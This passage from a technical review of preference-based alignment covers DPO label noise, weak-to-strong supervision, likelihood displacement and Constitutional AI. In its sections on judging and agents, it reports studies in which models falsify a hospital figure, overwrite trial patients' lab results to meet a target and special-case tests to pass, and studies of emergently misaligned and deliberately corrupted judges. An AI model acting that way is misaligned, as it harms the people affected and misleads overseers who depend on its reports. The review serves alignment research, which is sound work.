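The margin shrinks but keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy under the DPO loss reproduces exactly this shrunken preference.

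If p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and p̃ is 0.68. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. If the business-plan model can give only a flattering or a candid answer and starts out candid 10% of the time, the penalised optimum with β = 0.5 is 64% candid with clean labels and 33% with noisy ones. The noisy labels weaken the correction but still make the model more candid. Finding the sign of the margin also takes more labels, roughly in proportion to 1/(1−2ε)², which is about three times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

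Experiments show a similar tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of its labels randomised, 0.722 with three quarters randomised, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them randomised. Randomising a label flips it half the time, so randomising three quarters of the labels corresponds to ε = 0.375. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the win rate of a DPO-trained model on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the flip rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Liang and colleagues cite a much steeper loss elsewhere and put the noise in real preference data at 20% to 40%.

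If ε is known, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) can remove the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the corrected loss as

[(1−ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1−2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss and the second term swaps the two answers. At ε = 0.4 the division multiplies everything by five, including the chance variation in the sample.

Liang and colleagues use another method that doesn't require knowing ε. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their label, which can amplify wrong labels. If the policy favours the right answer by an implicit reward gap of 2, a correct label gets weight 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88. Their method reduces the weight of labels that strongly conflict with the policy's ranking, and it discards the pairs with the highest loss. With 40% artificial noise, win rates fell by at most 4%. The method is risky for a model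 with flawed judgement, because the labels that conflict most with the model's ranking may be the corrections it needs.

### Systematic errors reverse it

Now suppose that the judges are sound on 80% of prompts. On the other 20%, the user has put their savings into the plan, and the judges choose the candid answer only 30% of the time, to spare the user's feelings. The margin on those prompts is −0.4, the same as if the flip rate were 83%. With β = 0.5, training reduces candour on them from 10% to 2%.

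More data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. With 100 labels from these prompts, the estimate is about four standard errors on the wrong side of one half, and with 10,000 labels it is about 44. The problem isn't visible in the overall statistics either, because candour wins 70% of all comparisons, slightly more than the 68% in the random-noise example.

Real labels contain errors of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters' inconsistencies lean towards permissive judgements of harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models learn such shifts, and gives the example of a preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53. This small shift amounts to a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 0.1, optimisation then turns an even split between two answers into 77% to 23%.

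*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to detect this amplification. Researchers edit answers to add or remove one feature, then measure how strongly that feature correlates with people's verdicts and with the reward model's verdicts. If the correlation is stronger for the reward model, it relies on the feature more than people do.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from smaller ones and found that the student could outperform its supervisor. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation* and used it as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

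PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches with correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. If the ceiling were 90%, the PGR would be 0.25.

A student can beat its supervisor because it inherits only the errors it can represent. Li and Cai (2026) show this for linear students and squared error in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The supervisor's labels are f + e, where f is the truth and e is the error. Training projects these labels onto the set of functions the student can express. If that set contains f, the student keeps the part of e that lies inside the set and loses the part outside. The size of the lost part is the student's gain over the supervisor. In one of their examples,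 supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another.

This helps to explain why random and systematic errors have such different effects. A large model can hardly learn random slips except by memorising them, but it can learn a habit of rewarding flattery because the pattern is simple. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training for too long on weak labels. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether a student has improved, so some trusted labels are necessary. They construct two worlds that look identical without correct labels, but training on the same supervisor reduces the squared error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other.

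Other explanations rely on what the student already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple model that the student can learn easy features of the task from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats weak labels as a way to elicit features the strong model has already learned. On this account, weak supervision suits a flaw in conduct, because the model already has the right standard.

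Even so, *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels have persistently fallen short of those trained on correct ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents had almost closed the gap on one task. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter model's labels to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

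One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows that a weak supervisor may need to contribute very little. The method searches the strong model's internal activations for a distinction that stays consistent when the two answers swap places. The search does not reveal which side of the distinction means "better", so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels. Those labels also help to weight the training examples, but to identify the better side they only have to be right more often than wrong. If most of them shared a systematic error, the method would pick the wrong side.

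The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score on the true labels each time, which real supervisors of a superhuman model could not do. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

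### When both answers lose probability

In the four-answer example, the preferred answer's probability fell from 25% to 16.7%. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of fall *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It did no harm in the example because the lost probability went to better answers, but it can also go to worse ones.

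Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with a polite refusal 45% of the time, a curt refusal 45% of the time and cheerful compliance 10% of the time. A training pair prefers the polite refusal to the curt one. Both answers refuse, so they differ only in warmth. If the three responses have warmth scores of 1, 0 and 2, and training raises the weight on warmth by 2, their probabilities become 36%, 5% and 59%. The loss falls because the polite refusal is now seven times as likely as the curt one, but the model now complies most of the time.

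Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on single prompts to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The largest drop in the probability of "No" during training, averaged over ten runs, was from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They then used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. The model wrote two answers to each request, a judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

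Self-generated pairs are especially prone to this because two samples from one policy are often alike. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Using only the pairs in which both answers complied caused the same drop.

The theory in the paper leads to a test that can be run before training. Let H(y) be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token of answer y. The score is

⟨H(y⁺), H(y⁻)⟩ − ‖H(y⁺)‖²

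for preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The score correctly ranked subsets of data by how much displacement they caused, while counting differences in the text did not. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less.

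*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped the fall in the probability of preferred answers. The implicit reward of preferred answers stayed near zero while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2, so nearly all of the change came from suppressing bad answers. Another remedy changes the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.99% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss.

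Displacement may also explain an anomaly in the delta learning experiments. Training Tülu on pairs of answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse. Both answers in each pair were probably much better than Tülu's own, and both became less probable during training.

### Old labels and new answers

The model that produced 81 headings learned from people's hypothetical preference for three headings over two. Nobody had said that 81 was better than six. A reward model, or the implicit reward in DPO, extends a trend beyond the answers people judged, and optimisation then moves the policy towards answers that nobody judged.

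The same could happen with candour if the first example had a fifth answer, one step beyond plain candour, that dismissed the plan and its author with contempt. If all five answers start at 20%, raising θ to 0.5 increases the contemptuous answer's share to 43%, more than any other answer's. The original label was correct, but it compared only two forms of flattery and did not cover contempt.

Fresh labels fix this because they compare answers the model gives now. Once contempt becomes common, it appears in the new pairs, and a judge who prefers plain candour pushes the model away from it. Old pairs can't do this, however many there are, because none of the answers compared were contemptuous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeated data collection for this reason. When the preference pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the starting policy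 to imitate the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the two models but provides no new verdicts.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues simulated the problem with 100 possible answers in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). A weak student's answers centred on the 40th percentile of quality and a strong teacher's on the 80th. They fitted a reward model to 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's answers, then computed the best policy for it. The student improved but remained worse than a model that imitated the teacher. A lower β would in theory have improved the student more, but the student would also have exploited errors in the learned reward.

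Direct evidence that a model's current answers make better training pairs is mixed. Sharma and colleagues also swapped preference data between two models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs built around its own answers and 68.5% with pairs built around Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, neither difference is clear, and the choice of which model to train mattered far more than whose answers the pairs were built around. The delta learning gains for Tülu came entirely from other models' answers. Fresh labels should matter most when training moves the policy far or repeats for many rounds, but a single round of DPO doesn't test either case.

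Fresh rankings still depend on whether the model's samples include an acceptable answer. In *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators ranked four samples from a Qwen model for each of 21 image-description prompts, and only 11 prompts had an acceptable answer among the four. The paper also tested a method in which the annotator replaces the first wrong token and the model continues from there, as many times as necessary. This produced an acceptable answer for all 21 prompts in a median of 330 seconds, compared with 336 for ranking. In production use, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens in accepted answers, so the data stayed close to the model's own distribution.

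### Gains that came from a weak first stage

Sharma and colleagues question how much of AI feedback's success comes from the comparisons. In popular datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the imitation stage, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, provided the preferences for the next stage. With this mismatch, feedback raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for most base models.

The researchers then had the base models imitate GPT-4's answers from the start, with no preference stage. This matched or beat the full procedure for every base model they tried. The preference stage added little or nothing when GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, and the result was similar when Claude supplied both. The comparison should have favoured the preference stage, because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final test.

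The preference stage had therefore mostly repaired a poor first stage. A misaligned model also starts out poor, so a large gain from feedback may be real and still be weak evidence that comparisons were the best remedy. If someone can write good answers, the experiment needs a control in which the model is trained to imitate them. Comparisons are most useful when nobody can write a good answer but a judge can still tell which of two bad ones is better.

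## Whether a model can judge better than it behaves

Comparisons help only if the judge can tell which answer is better. A model that judges its own answers must therefore be better at recognising good behaviour than at producing it. Researchers first measured this difference on tasks such as mathematics, where answers can be checked against an answer key.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement that comes from filtering a model's answers through its own verdicts. Let J(π) be the average true quality of the policy's answers. A judge gives each answer a weight, for example 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives a filtered policy π_w, and

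gap = J(π_w) − J(π)

Suppose the business-plan model is candid in 10% of its answers and, as a judge, passes 80% of the candid answers and 30% of the flattering ones. Then 23% of the passing answers are candid (0.08/0.35), so the gap is 13 percentage points. Most of the passing answers are still flattering, but training on them would make the model more candid. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between quality and weight divided by the average weight, so it is positive whenever better answers tend to get higher weights.

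Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement. In the example, that room is 0.9, so the relative gap is 14%.

They measured the absolute and relative gaps on Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem and judged every answer once. Under one judging prompt, the model said whether the answer was correct. Under another, it reasoned and then gave a score from 1 to 10, and under a third, it compared answers in a knockout tournament. On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap under the scoring prompt grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Under nearly every prompt, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems.

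There was almost no gap on trivia. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one point. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, and filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy on 4-by-4 puzzles from 9% to 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles because they could not carry out the check.

These models are now old, and later work has revised the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could recall it. Recall usually caught up with enough training, but it collapsed when the models were trained further on unrelated facts, while recognition held up better. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through similar stages on stock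 prices and basketball scores, with recognition ahead of recall where coverage was thin.

So there is a factual gap, at least for facts that a model has half learned. The two studies also used different tests. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to reject wrong answers that someone else had chosen. But a model that trains on its own output has to reject its own mistakes, which it already finds plausible.

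They also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that accepts both answers can't judge between them. If values behave like facts, training that changes a model's conduct may leave it with both its old standard and a new one.

### The gap in moral choices

Most questions of value have no answer key, so nobody can compute J directly. Researchers can still test whether a model acts against its own judgments.

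*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's judgments with its actions in 248 scenarios where breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana, a hospital administrator, has to report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model chose an action as Dana and, in a separate call, said as an observer which action was right. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

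Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in 19% of the scenarios that could reveal a conflict. Without the pressure, the rate was 10%. The uncertainty range for the difference just touches zero, but a finer measure, based on the probability of each option, showed a clear excess of about 5 points. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the test, which let the model reason before judging but made it act at once.

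Post-training determined whether this gap appeared. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, but the test detected none in Tülu 3, which starts from the same pretrained weights.

OLMo-3 also lacked a sound verdict in many of the 208 main scenarios. Its judgements were unstable in 74, and in another 22 it broke the norm and judged that doing so was right.

Agents with real tools behave similarly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks tied to performance targets. One agent, which had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, found only 30 and overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them eligible. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Models often judged their own runs unethical afterwards.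 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they act as agents.

### The latent value hypothesis

Young proposes the *latent value hypothesis* as an explanation. Pretraining text contains much discussion of right and wrong, so a model that learns to predict it also encodes human values. Ordinary answers make little use of this encoding, because most next-token prediction has nothing to do with values. Using a constitution to query the model about values directly retrieves them and makes them available as training labels.

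Young turns this into a linear model. A vector h(x,y) stands for the network's internal representation of answer y to prompt x, and three directions in the same space describe values, conduct and judgement:

- **v\*** is the direction of true values. The true safety of an answer is ⟨h, v\*⟩ plus noise.
- **w** is the direction of default generation. The log-probability of an answer is ⟨h, w⟩ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
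- **v_c** is the direction that constitution c activates. The judge's reward for an answer is ⟨h, v_c⟩.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the penalised objective changes the generation direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩

where Σ_w is the covariance matrix of h over the starting model's answers. This is the earlier covariance between the judge's score and true safety in vector form, so the model improves if ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩ > 0. A covariance of this kind also fixes the sign of the gap that Song and colleagues measured.

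Young gives an example with two features, the first of which is safety, so v\* = (1, 0). The starting model has w = (0.1, 0.995), which puts little weight on safety. A good constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305), or (0.63, 0.78) after scaling to length 1, so the weight on safety rises from 0.1 to 0.63. A bad constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) gives (−0.7, 1.595), which scales to (−0.40, 0.92), so the model now favours unsafe answers.

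The proof that such *adversarial constitutions* exist is similar. Pretraining text includes writing that endorses deception and violence, so a model encodes those norms as well. If some constitution activates a direction that correlates negatively with v\*, the formula gives a negative change in safety, which means training makes the model less safe. The proof assumes that a prompt can activate such a direction, which is hard to doubt because a constitution could ask for the more harmful answer. The harder problem is that the theory gives no way to predict from a constitution's wording which direction it will activate.

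Even a perfect constitution can't retrieve values that the model never encoded. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model encodes, and let σ be the standard deviation of true safety. A judge who knows the true safety of two random answers and picks the safer one gains σ/√π on average, about 0.56σ, over a random choice. A judge who sees only the encoded part gains ρ times as much. The shortfall is therefore at least

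(1−ρ)σ/√π

This comes to 0.06σ at ρ = 0.9 and 0.28σ at ρ = 0.5. More labels from the same judge do not reduce it. Young expects larger models to encode values better, and cites experiments in which alignment quality fell by 4% when a smaller model did the labelling and by another 11% with an even smaller one.

### Does a constitution point at true values?

The hypothesis explains successful self-correction only if v_c lies close to v\*. Young assumes this closeness and does not derive it. To argue that judgement beats generation, Young assumes that the constitution is almost perfectly aligned with true values. The paper reports no new experiments.

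Closeness would not be enough, because the condition also involves Σ_w. Take the good constitution, (0.95, 0.31), and suppose the second feature is thoroughness. Suppose its standard deviation across the model's answers is five times that of safety, and that the two have a correlation of −0.8 because thorough answers to dangerous questions give more away. The change in safety is then proportional to 0.95 × 1 + 0.31 × (−4) = −0.29. The constitution points almost straight at safety but makes the model less safe, because thoroughness varies so much more than safety that even a small weight on it outweighs the direct push towards safety.

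Young concedes that the theory fails for qualities such as assertiveness, which have no fixed direction of improvement because the best amount is in the middle. A constitution that calls for more assertiveness would help a timid model but harm an overbearing one. A constitution may also improve a model on one value at the expense of another. If the directions for two values are at right angles, only a quarter of the directions in their plane improve both.

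Other parts of the hypothesis have better support. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing about 0.001% or less of a model's parameters sharply reduced its ability to write harmful answers but left it largely able to detect and explain harm. The two abilities can therefore be separated inside the network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which linear classifiers recovered moral categories from a model's internal activations, as the linear model requires. It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity, so the direction a constitution activates may shift with the rest of the prompt.

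Reblitz-Richardson's experiments give more direct evidence of what a model takes from a written principle. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced violations in both models that judged better than they behaved. In further scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. A constitution is also a set of written rules, so a model may arrive at what its text requires even where that differs from the underlying value.

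### Misaligned models as judges

Researchers can deliberately misalign a model to test whether it still judges behaviour well when it behaves badly itself. One way is to induce *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Each copy then rated its own and the others' answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and the researchers compared these ratings with those of GPT-4o mini. All six overrated the harm in harmless answers and underrated it in harmful ones. The financial-advice model typically rated the most harmless answers about two points too high.

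Weckauff and colleagues caution that this apparent corruption of judgement could be regression to the mean, since a noisy rater also gives too many middling scores. Self-training depends on the ranking of answers, which average errors do not measure. If harmful answers still tend to get higher harm ratings than harmless ones, the covariance is smaller but keeps its sign.

Their other tests suggest that the models can still tell harmful text from harmless text. In one, each model saw its own answer beside an alternative of opposite harmfulness and chose the one it would be more likely to write. The financial-advice model chose 99% of its highly harmful answers. The insecure-code model chose only 14% of its highly harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. Both patterns require some sensitivity to harm.

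The models trained on financial, medical or sports advice said in at least 96% of trials that they resembled a misaligned AI system. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the description of an aligned system every time, even though at least one of their ten answers was harmful for 65% to 97% of the questions. The earlier study *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than their base models do. Describing itself as misaligned does not show that a model judges well, because a model playing a villain would do the same.

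In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) corrupted the judge itself, a strong open reward model based on Llama 8B. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, medicine or finance, with the harmful advice labelled as better. As a control, they trained another copy on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one labelled as better. They then tested each version on advice from eight fields and on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

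| Version of the reward model | Prefers harmful advice | Prefers harmful answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Trained on politeness | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 36.9% |

The corrupted versions lost only about 5 points on a standard benchmark for reward models and still scored higher than an unmodified competitor. A developer who relied on the overall score could easily miss the damage.

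Puri and Prakash gave the same pairs to the chat model the reward model was built from. After DPO, the chat model assigned a higher length-adjusted probability to the harmful answer in 67% to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. Yet none of the 800 answers it wrote to open questions counted as misaligned. This suggests that a model can come to favor harmful answers while still showing no misalignment on a common test, although relative probability is not the same as an explicit verdict.

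### Preference for its own answers

A judge with sound values may still favour its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this *self-preference bias*. This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) looks only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse than the competing one. As a control, it replaces the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its votes reflect uncertainty about which answer is better rather than a preference for its own. Across 16 models, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias.

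The remaining effect was concentrated in certain models. On a set of open-ended chat requests, the control removed the whole effect for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. It left about 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, it left 23 points.

The effect on self-training depends on where the answers come from. If the model wrote both answers in a pair, a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out, but a bonus for its usual style still favours the more typical answer. Suppose the business-plan model's judge gives candour a reward of 1 and flattery 0, then adds 0.5 for flattery because it sounds familiar. With β = 0.5, training raises candour from 10% to 23%, whereas an unbiased judge would have raised it to 45%. A bonus of 1 would leave candour at 10%. If a person or another model supplies the better answer, even a fixed bonus for the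 model's own work favours the worse one.

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, letting models vote on their own runs changed the verdict in only 6 of 318 cases. However, each verdict was the median of four judges' votes, so a single biased vote could rarely change it. A model that trains on its own verdicts has no other judges to offset its bias. Song and colleagues found that models most often scored their own answers 10 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate good answers from bad ones.

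These biases do more harm during training, because training favours whatever the judge overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports cases from production systems in which automatic prompt optimisation began to copy the judge's phrasing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play against a judge with no reference answers produced errors that judges from other model families also missed. Using another company's model as the judge may therefore not expose such errors.

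### Which flawed starts leave a usable judge

A model with a conduct flaw can still judge answers, because by definition it can tell the good answer from the bad one. A developer could use OLMo-3's verdict on the hospital figures to train it not to falsify them. OLMo-3 judged better as an observer, with time to reason, than it acted as Dana, so the judging prompt should put the model in the observer's position.

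When a model's flaw is local, the model may judge equally well but never be shown the failure. The agents that falsified records under pressure often condemned those runs later, so a developer could have a model review complete recordings of its own work under pressure.

If the flaw is in the model's judgement, the model can't be trusted as the only judge, but outside labels can reveal the problem. A judge that agrees with trusted labels on 60 of 100 pairs of the model's own answers is two standard errors above the 50 expected by chance. Song and colleagues point out that even a reliably wrong judge becomes useful once a small labelled set shows that its scores need reversing.

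Reversing the judge's scores works only where the judge is consistently wrong. The reward model that Puri and Prakash trained on harmful financial advice scored the harmful answer higher in 98% of advice pairs, but in only 3% of pairs about historical figures. A developer who checked it on advice alone and reversed its scores everywhere would make it wrong on nearly all pairs about historical figures.

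## Rewriting its own answers under written principles

A model that judges answers can only choose between ones that already exist. If it can see what is wrong with an answer, it may also be able to write a better one on request, and developers can then train it on that rewrite. This method suits a model that behaves well only when asked to.

### Context distillation

The simplest version is *context distillation*. For each prompt x, the model answers with an added instruction c in view, such as "point out any serious flaw". The developers then delete the instruction and train the model to give the same answer to x alone. If π is the frozen starting model and π_θ is the copy in training, the loss is

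−E[log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π(y|x,c)

Apart from a term that training cannot change, this equals KL(π(·|x,c) ‖ π_θ(·|x)). It is smallest when the trained model without the instruction behaves exactly as the starting model did with it.

On the first step, the average push on the parameters is Σ π(y|x,c) ∇log π(y|x). The same sum weighted by π(y|x) is zero, which is why unfiltered imitation corrects nothing. Subtracting it gives

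average push = Σ [π(y|x,c) − π(y|x)] ∇log π(y|x)

An instruction that doesn't change the model's answers therefore teaches it nothing. If an instruction raises the business-plan model's candour from 10% to 60%, complete training multiplies the odds of candour by 13.5. A judge that scores candour one point above flattery would need β = 0.38 to have the same effect. But if the instruction is "be kind" and the model responds by flattering more, so that candour drops to 4%, training on those answers would make the model less candid even without the instruction.

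So the method needs a model that behaves better when asked to on the prompts where the flaw appears. Models with conduct flaws should usually meet this condition, and Young's latent value hypothesis offers a reason. Developers can check before training by comparing answers with and without the instruction. They can also use a judge to filter the instructed answers. If 60% of those answers are candid and the rest flattering, and the judge passes 80% of the candid ones and 30% of the flattering ones, then 80% of the answers that pass are candid.

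Developers can also replace the instruction instead of deleting it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had given them under prompts that permit misbehaviour. The difference that drives the update becomes π(y|x,c_good) − π(y|x,c_bad), which is larger if permitting misbehaviour makes the model behave worse. The method reduced sycophancy and kept models from learning to write code that passes incorrect tests by treating them as special cases.

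The opposite contrast does harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues collected solutions to coding problems under a prompt that encouraged such special-casing, then kept only the honest solutions and deleted the prompt. Training on just 146 of these made GPT-4o cheat more often. GPT-4.1, which already cheated at a high rate, cheated less after this training, but every model tested cheated more than it did after ordinary training. The filter had removed the bad actions but not all the reasoning the prompt had encouraged. In half of the samples, the model mentioned a test case while working through the problem, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests.

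### Constitutional AI

The best-known version of this approach is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers started with models of up to 52 billion parameters that they had trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone. This training built in a conduct flaw, because the models would attempt whatever people asked for, including harmful requests.

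In the first stage, the model answers a prompt designed to elicit harm. It then criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. In its critique, it noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and in its revision it advised against it. Given a prompt x and a principle c, the model draws an answer y₀ from π(y|x), a critique z from π(z|x,y₀,c) and a revision y₁ from π(y|x,y₀,z,c). The training data pairs y₁ with x alone, so this is context distillation with a longer context.

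The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on all the revisions and added the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to preserve helpfulness.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones helped less clearly. A simple calculation gives the same pattern. If each revision makes a flattering answer candid with probability 0.5 and a candid one flattering with probability 0.1, the share of candid answers rises from 10% to 54% after one revision and 72% after two, then levels off at about 83%.

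Skipping the critiques lowered harmlessness scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when its revisions were better than the original answers. In large models, most of the improvement apparently came from the request to remove harmful content. Adding more principles did not raise harmlessness scores, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make the revisions more varied.

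The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model, which then scored the answers of the model being trained. The first stage had already made harmless answers common, so reinforcement learning didn't have to discover them.

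Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better answers. They judged the model trained only through the first stage to be more harmless than its helpful-only predecessor, but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the second stage, it was more harmless than both, without much loss of helpfulness. Part of its lead over the model trained on human labels may come from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones, whereas the older labels used to train the other model probably rewarded evasion.

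Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got the best results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference implies a reward gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference, so the limit kept each verdict's effect small. Without the limit, the policy's answers became more extreme.

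Training for too long made the policy respond harshly to harmful prompts or use stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user they were "valued and worthy". Such phrases presumably scored well with the reward model wherever they appeared.

### Replications on small models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's biggest model. Zhang first trained it to follow instructions using answers from GPT-4, then trained it on 10,000 of its own revised answers. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose one answer from each pair the model wrote, and DPO on 5,000 of these pairs replaced reinforcement learning.

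Attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, a relative drop of about 40%. The model's average score on a conversation benchmark also fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

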